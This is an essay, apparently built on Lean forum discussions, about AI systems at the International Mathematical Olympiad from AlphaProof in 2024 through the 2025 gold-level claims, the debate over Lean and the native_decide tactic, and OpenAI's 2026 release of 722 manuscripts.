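Morrison and Buzzard had disagreed on 25 July about whether such systems would be useful in research. Buzzard thought they wouldn't be. He argued that olympiad problems can be solved with a short list of known techniques, while research can take months or years, and that the interesting conjectures in his own field couldn't yet even be stated in Lean. Morrison thought research use was much closer. A mathematician trying to show that A implies C often thinks of an intermediate statement B, and would like to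 know whether A implies B before building on it. Morrison argued that a machine that could sometimes confirm this would help even if nobody could read its proof. Buzzard first took this to mean that the machine would come up with B, which he agreed would be powerful. So part of the disagreement was about which tasks count as research. Luigi Massacci objected that Google can do far more computing in an hour than a mathematician with a laptop, who might have to wait decades for an answer.

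Two other remarks in the thread anticipated later work. Will Sawin proposed testing AI on a public list of unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Myers expected that among a thousand unsolved problems a few would have simple solutions that people had missed. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a later DeepMind system, resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes AlphaProof Code, whose agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal.

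I think this mostly vindicates Morrison, and the price addresses Massacci's point. But Nexus is a set of agents built on general Gemini models (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, *KI in der Mathematik*, 2026), so its results are weak evidence of what the 2024 system could have done for a working mathematician. AlphaProof's developers acknowledged limitations on difficult problems of other kinds, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

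### The October conclusion

In October 2024 forum members found a recorded talk by David Silver, who advised the AlphaProof project. Rute watched it and concluded that the new or partly new ideas all came from using language models for autoformalization, generating variants and proposing answers. "But the workhorse is still just Alpha-Zero-style MCTS and RL", he wrote (Monte Carlo tree search and reinforcement learning).

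The Nature paper confirms this description. The training set grew from about a million problems in prose to 80 million formal statements, because the translation model produced many different versions of each problem. As Rute had noted after the talk, a wrong translation does little harm in training, because it is still a precise statement that the solver can try to prove or disprove. Only the contest problems had to be translated exactly, so people translated those.

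In Wieser's thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), Oliver Tacmon quoted the passage on the proposed answers. The team gave the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model Python and some hand-written examples, and had it generate hundreds of candidate answers to Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6. The right answer was among them for all four problems. AlphaProof could then discard bad candidates, such as "all integers" for Problem 1, by disproving them. Rute hadn't been able to tell from the talk whether the variants or the answers came first. According to the passage, finding the answer came before the proof.

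It also corrects a suspicion in *alphaproof and the imo* that AlphaProof may never have tried to prove the right answer to Problem 5. Gemini had found that answer, but AlphaProof failed to prove it. The essay based its suspicion on a later model, o4-mini-high, which didn't include the right answer when asked for 300 likely ones.

It was unclear whether tree search was the best choice. In July, Jiang had quoted Stanislas Polu, who had tried hard to make Monte Carlo tree search useful for theorem proving and suspected that a simpler method, expert iteration, would do as well. In expert iteration, a model attempts many problems, trains on the proofs that succeed and tries again. Rute replied that Monte Carlo tree search is a way of learning as well as searching. He said it wasn't clearly the best way to search, but the appendix to Meta's paper on an earlier prover, HyperTree Proof Search, suggested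 that it learned much faster than expert iteration. By 2026, the language model had become more important relative to tree search. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that a basic agent, in which a language model writes proofs and Lean checks them, could replicate the nine Erdős results, though at a higher cost on the hardest problems.

### How much computing it took

Van Doorn wondered on the first day how much computing power DeepMind had used. *NanoProof* (2026), a paper on a prover that uses much less computing power, collects DeepMind's reported figures in TPU-days. A TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips.

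| Stage | TPU-days |
|---|---|
| Initial training of the network | 10 |
| Autoformalization | 100,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80,000 |
| Training on variants of a test problem | 500 per problem |

Rute's first impression, that AlphaProof used "massive compute", was correct. If a run lasts three days, 500 TPU-days means about 170 chips working on one problem. By the conversion rates in *NanoProof*, 500 TPU-days is slightly more compute than Meta used to train all of HyperTree Proof Search. Autoformalization, one of the ideas Rute credited to language models, used more compute than the reinforcement learning Rute called the workhorse.

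The figure of 500 TPU-days comes from a benchmark of 244 problems, and the contest runs may have used more or less. The totals also don't show how much of the success came from training on variants and how much from the additional computing, because the system used that computing to train on variants. In February 2026 Thomas Moulin asked in Wieser's 2025 thread why a chart in the Nature paper marks Problem 2 of 2024 as unsolved when the paper also prints AlphaProof's proof of it. The chart may show a run with a smaller budget, but nobody had replied by the end of that month.

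## The 2025 gold-level claims: who checked what

Shortly before the 2025 olympiad, held in Australia in July, nobody outside the AI companies knew how many of them would take part or who would judge the results. In Jiang's thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025), Kevin Buzzard worried that companies with poor results would keep quiet. The mathematician Patrick Massot had heard that the AlphaProof team didn't want to compete because a gold medal would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure, though he added that this could be a bluff.

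### Rute's questions before the contest

On 28 June Rute hoped that someone who understood IMO marking would test the existing language models right after the contest. One candidate was MathArena, a website that runs models on new competition problems. Rute asked Joseph Myers whether MathArena had marked the models' attempts at the USA olympiad fairly. Myers couldn't say, because he didn't know the American marking schemes. For the IMO, he thought a proper comparison with students required the coordinators' own scheme, which isn't public, so companies should have arranged for some coordinators to mark the AI scripts after the students'.

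Myers also wanted the AI to decide which attempt to submit. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, but if a person picks out the correct attempt, that person has helped solve the problem.

Rute's other question, on 16 July, was which Lean statements the entrants would use. A statement written by a model may be wrong, and a team that writes its own can, as Buzzard pointed out, try several versions until its system makes progress on one. Myers's shared statements would have avoided that, but Rute doubted that teams would adopt them, "for many obvious reasons", which he didn't list. Software compatibility may have been one, since Myers's files needed a recent version of Lean and Andy Jiang guessed that some teams were using an older or customized copy of Lean's library.

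Only one group working in Lean, Numina, had publicly said it would compete. Others could have run the open models themselves, but Rute warned in Myers's thread that this could be expensive and complicated. The result would mean little without the right system prompt, looping strategy (how the model retries after a failure) and version of Lean. Rute was also suspicious of prompts that didn't tell a model the problems were from the IMO, because some of them look easy. For example, Rute had tried Problem 6 and knew the solution must be wrong because it was too easy for the IMO.

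Rute praised MathArena's analysis as systematic. Jiang had predicted 8 to 21 points for the best public models, and they scored at the low end of that range. Ralph Furman, who ran his own tests, noticed that the app for the model Grok 4 searched the web for the problem and its solution, so even a new problem can leak within hours.

### Four results

OpenAI announced its score on 19 July, the olympiad's closing day. According to Jiang's thread *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025), three former IMO medallists marked the proofs and awarded 35 points. OpenAI published the proofs, and the score came from five complete solutions, so no partial credit was involved. Jiang found the style of the proofs clear, but another forum user couldn't understand them and complained that the score would depend on how charitable the marker was. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had declined an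 invitation to a Lean version of the contest and that the IMO had never offered it a prose version.

Google DeepMind followed on 21 July with the same score for Gemini Deep Think, which also wrote in prose. This time the IMO's own graders marked the solutions. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, quoted in Thaman's thread, said the graders found them clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

The other two companies used Lean. The research team of the Chinese company ByteDance (ByteDance Seed, 2025) reported 30 points for Seed-Prover, with two points on Problem 1, seven each on Problems 2 to 5, and none on Problem 6. On 28 July, the start-up Harmonic presented Lean proofs of five problems, produced by its system Aristotle.

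| | OpenAI's model | Gemini Deep Think | Seed-Prover | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 19 July | 21 July | 23 July | 28 July |
| Result | 35 points | 35 points | 30 points | five problems, no official score |
| Language of the proofs | English | English | Lean, except for geometry | Lean |
| Checker | three former medallists | IMO coordinators | Lean, with the score confirmed by the IMO | Lean, plus its compiler for two problems |
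| Author of the formal statements | none needed | none needed | people, by hand | Harmonic |
| Time | two sessions of 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours | up to three days, then four more for Problem 1 | not disclosed |

The IMO could confirm only that the proofs were correct, which is less than the headlines implied. Dolinar said that the organizers "cannot validate the methods, including the amount of compute used", or confirm whether people had helped or whether anyone could reproduce the results. The times in the table therefore come from the companies. In its announcement, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. But Junyan Xu pointed out that neither leading company had said how much computing power it used during the reported times.

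All four systems failed on Problem 6. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that, based on difficulty ratings from the US team's coach, an olympiad usually has two hard problems, but 2025 had only one. A system could therefore reach the gold threshold without solving a hard problem.

### Problem 1 in prose and in Lean

Problem 1 took Seed-Prover a week, although the proof is short in prose. A line is "sunny" if it isn't horizontal, vertical or parallel to the line x + y = 0. For a given n of at least 3, the points (a, b) where a and b are positive integers and a + b ≤ n + 1 form a triangle with n points on each side. The problem asks for which values of k a set of n different lines, exactly k of them sunny, can cover all these points.

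The three sides together contain 3(n − 1) points. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of these points, so n such lines cover at most 2n. If n is 4 or more, 2n is less than 3(n − 1), so one of the lines must run along a side, and that line isn't sunny. Removing it and its points leaves the same problem for n − 1, with the same k. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, where there are only six points, and checking the cases shows that k can be 0, 1 or 3 but not 2. Adding sides back to those three solutions gives solutions for every larger n.

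Seed-Prover found the right constructions during the contest, which is presumably why it received two points on this problem. The complete proof took four more days of search and 4,000 lines of Lean. It would have raised Seed-Prover's total to 35 points, but it came too late to count.

The wording of the formal statement may have affected the problem's difficulty. Myers's version uses actual lines in the Euclidean plane, and Furman wondered whether a version built on natural numbers would be easier. ByteDance and Harmonic each used their own statements, so their results on this problem are hard to compare. When Myers asked Harmonic why it had used its own, its chief executive, Tudor Achim, replied in Meiburg's thread that there had been no official AI competition and so no official statements. Myers believed the IMO had been ready to supply some, but that all the companies it was dealing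 with had asked for the problems only in English.

### Harmonic's answers and its compiler

Myers noticed in Harmonic's video that the statement given to Aristotle already contained the answer, as in easy mode. This mattered a lot in 2025 because all five non-geometry problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Achim explained that a separate system had proposed the answers and passed no reasoning to the prover.

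AlphaProof had also received candidate answers from another model, and Rute had said on 18 July that any good Lean prover could work this way, so using a separate system isn't a flaw in itself. But DeepMind eventually described its process, while Achim said Harmonic had no more to share. The mathematician Emily Riehl asked whether the separate system wrote the whole formal statement or only an answer for people to insert, and how long each stage took. Nobody from Harmonic answered in the thread.

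The other objection concerned `native_decide`, a Lean tactic for proving statements by computation. The ordinary `decide` tactic has Lean's kernel carry out the computation, whereas `native_decide` compiles it into a fast program, runs it and accepts the result as an axiom. A compiler bug could then let a false statement through. Niels Voss argued that a `native_decide` proof from an untrusted author deserves no more credit than one that still contains the placeholder `sorry`. He would still accept a solution if replacing the tactic took only a trivial edit.

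Harmonic's solutions to Problems 3 and 4 relied on it. Alex Meiburg, speaking for the team, counted one use in Problem 3 and 15 across two alternative proofs of Problem 4. Many confirm very simple facts, such as that 2 divides 8 exactly three times. Kim Morrison checked them all and judged them correct. Two were uncomfortable, though, because the program ran into an error and carried on with a default value. Problem 4 involves a number's three largest proper divisors, and Harmonic's statement of the problem picked them out of a list with an operation that returns a default when the list is too short.

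Achim defended the tactic as very powerful. He said that Harmonic rarely found errors in it and reported those it did find, and that Aristotle could run without it "with little reduction in performance". On 2 August Rute asked whether Geoffrey Irving had tried `fast_decide`, a safer replacement Irving had written, on Harmonic's proofs. Irving hadn't. Meiburg replied the next day that neither `fast_decide` nor the standard alternatives would work in most of these places, because the kernel can't evaluate the functions involved. Someone would have to prove these small facts another way.

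The dispute was over whether to call the solutions formally verified, though few people doubted that they were right. Myers counted a proof as an informal solution if it needed a person to review it, even if it was written in Lean. By that rule, Aristotle produced three formal solutions and two informal ones.

### Was Lean still needed?

In 2024, a major selling point of Lean had been that it was the only way for an AI to do well at the IMO. On 20 July 2025, Rute wrote in Asher's thread that this was "starting to change", based on OpenAI's result. DeepMind's announcement the next day strengthened the point. The two prose systems reached 35 points in hours, while Seed-Prover took days to reach 30.

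Rute didn't conclude that Lean was obsolete. Several recent Lean provers had shown that general methods for training language models carry over to Lean almost directly. ByteDance's Delta Prover, which soon followed, puts existing language models in a loop with Lean without training a new one. Rute asked in the thread *Delta Prover* (2025) how it was related to Seed-Prover, also from ByteDance. The two were separate projects, but Seed-Prover used some of Delta Prover's techniques.

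Rute was most interested in OpenAI's method because it seemed to work where checking is hard. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Lean provides this for complete proofs but not for some of the work around them, including autoformalization, correcting mistakes in formal statements and splitting a proof into lemmas. For example, the proof of Problem 1 splits naturally into two lemmas. The first is that some line must run along a side when n is at least 4, and the second settles n = 3. Lean can confirm that the two together imply the theorem, but it would also accept a useless split in which one lemma restates the theorem. If OpenAI could train a model on prose proofs, which are also hard to mark automatically, the same approach might teach a model to split proofs well.

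This was a reasonable hope, but it depended on OpenAI's own description of its work. Jiang wanted a paper on the methods before he would believe that the model hadn't been tuned for the IMO.

Massot objected that the thread had nothing to do with Lean or formal methods. Buzzard agreed, and also found it distasteful that OpenAI had announced its result early while other companies waited. Myers had reported that the jury and coordinators generally felt such announcements were rude so close to the contest, and that coordinators favoured waiting at least a week after the closing ceremony. Of the four companies, only Harmonic waited that long. Rute, who had created the channel, thought the discussion fit its history but promised to accept the administrators' decision.

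Early on 21 July Rute suggested pausing discussion of OpenAI's model until the other results were out. Rute and Justin Asher, who had started the thread, had agreed privately that this was best "out of respect for the kids at the IMO". DeepMind announced its result less than 17 hours later. Jiang posted the news and offered to delete the post if it broke the embargo.

### Perfect scores in 2026

AI systems reportedly solved every problem at the next olympiad, in Shanghai. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported a perfect score for a model by the Chinese social media company RedNote. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a news report in Ukrainian, adds that Huawei claimed a perfect score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 students had perfect scores. RedNote said that the companies received the problems after the students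 had sat the exam, that the rules forbade human help, and that it sent its solutions to the IMO's organizers for marking. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored the full 42 points.

### Rute's next test

Rute had proposed a harder test on the day of OpenAI's 2025 announcement. In Jiang's speculation thread, Chris Birkbeck said he would like to see OpenAI use the same computing power on Formal Conjectures, a collection of conjectures stated in Lean. Rute asked what would happen if the model returned a claimed solution in English: "Would you read it?" He called this the next test for AI that does mathematics in prose. The AI would have to be right often enough for its proofs to be worth reading, or filter out its own wrong answers.

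Olympiad scripts have a marking scheme and coordinators whose job is to read them, but a claimed proof of an open problem has neither, and checking it can take an expert days. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* recalls that G. H. Hardy took the time to decipher the letter that the unknown Srinivasa Ramanujan sent him in 1913. Forum members were less willing to read such a proof from an AI. Martin Dvořák answered "No." Birkbeck would spend about ten minutes on it, because AI models had made up plausible theorems when he asked them about open questions. Jiang would read the first solution but perhaps not a second if the first was wrong. Kelly Davis wanted both a Lean proof and a readable version, and Asher would have been surprised if a model could solve a hard conjecture but couldn't formalize the proof.

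The two ways to pass Rute's test are closely related. Suppose a system claims 100 proofs, ten of them are right, and each takes a day to check. Checking them all takes ten days per correct proof. If the system first discards 87 of the 90 wrong proofs and one of the right ones, 12 remain and nine are correct. Checking then takes a day and a third per correct proof. So the proofs from a system that is usually wrong can still be worth reading if it filters out most of its mistakes.

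The olympiad gives no credit for that ability, since a wrong solution and a blank page both score zero. Rute had suggested in a December 2024 Bluesky post that benchmarks should penalize wrong answers heavily but not blank ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four, for example, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 80% likely to be right.

Mathematicians faced Rute's question on a large scale when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the papers covered 372 problems and that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Three out of 722 is a very low rate, but it counts only the errors found within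 a day.

About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Xena, a project that Buzzard founded. None of the three withdrawn papers had any. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

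For the other 250 or so, a reader can check the formal statement instead of the whole proof. This can still be a lot of work. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, from a different project, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions. Someone also has to compile the code, which for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took a machine with 96 cores. In mid-November Xena saw no reason to expect OpenAI's code to fail these checks, but nobody had yet done them systematically.

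The release bears out Asher's expectation that a model able to solve open problems would also be able to write Lean. It also gives Davis the combination of prose and code for many of the results. Rute's question still applies to the 400 or so papers without code. OpenAI's own checks missed at least one error, a wrong sign that invalidated three papers. Mathematicians will have to read the rest, or someone will have to formalize them, to find out whether they are right often enough to be worth reading.
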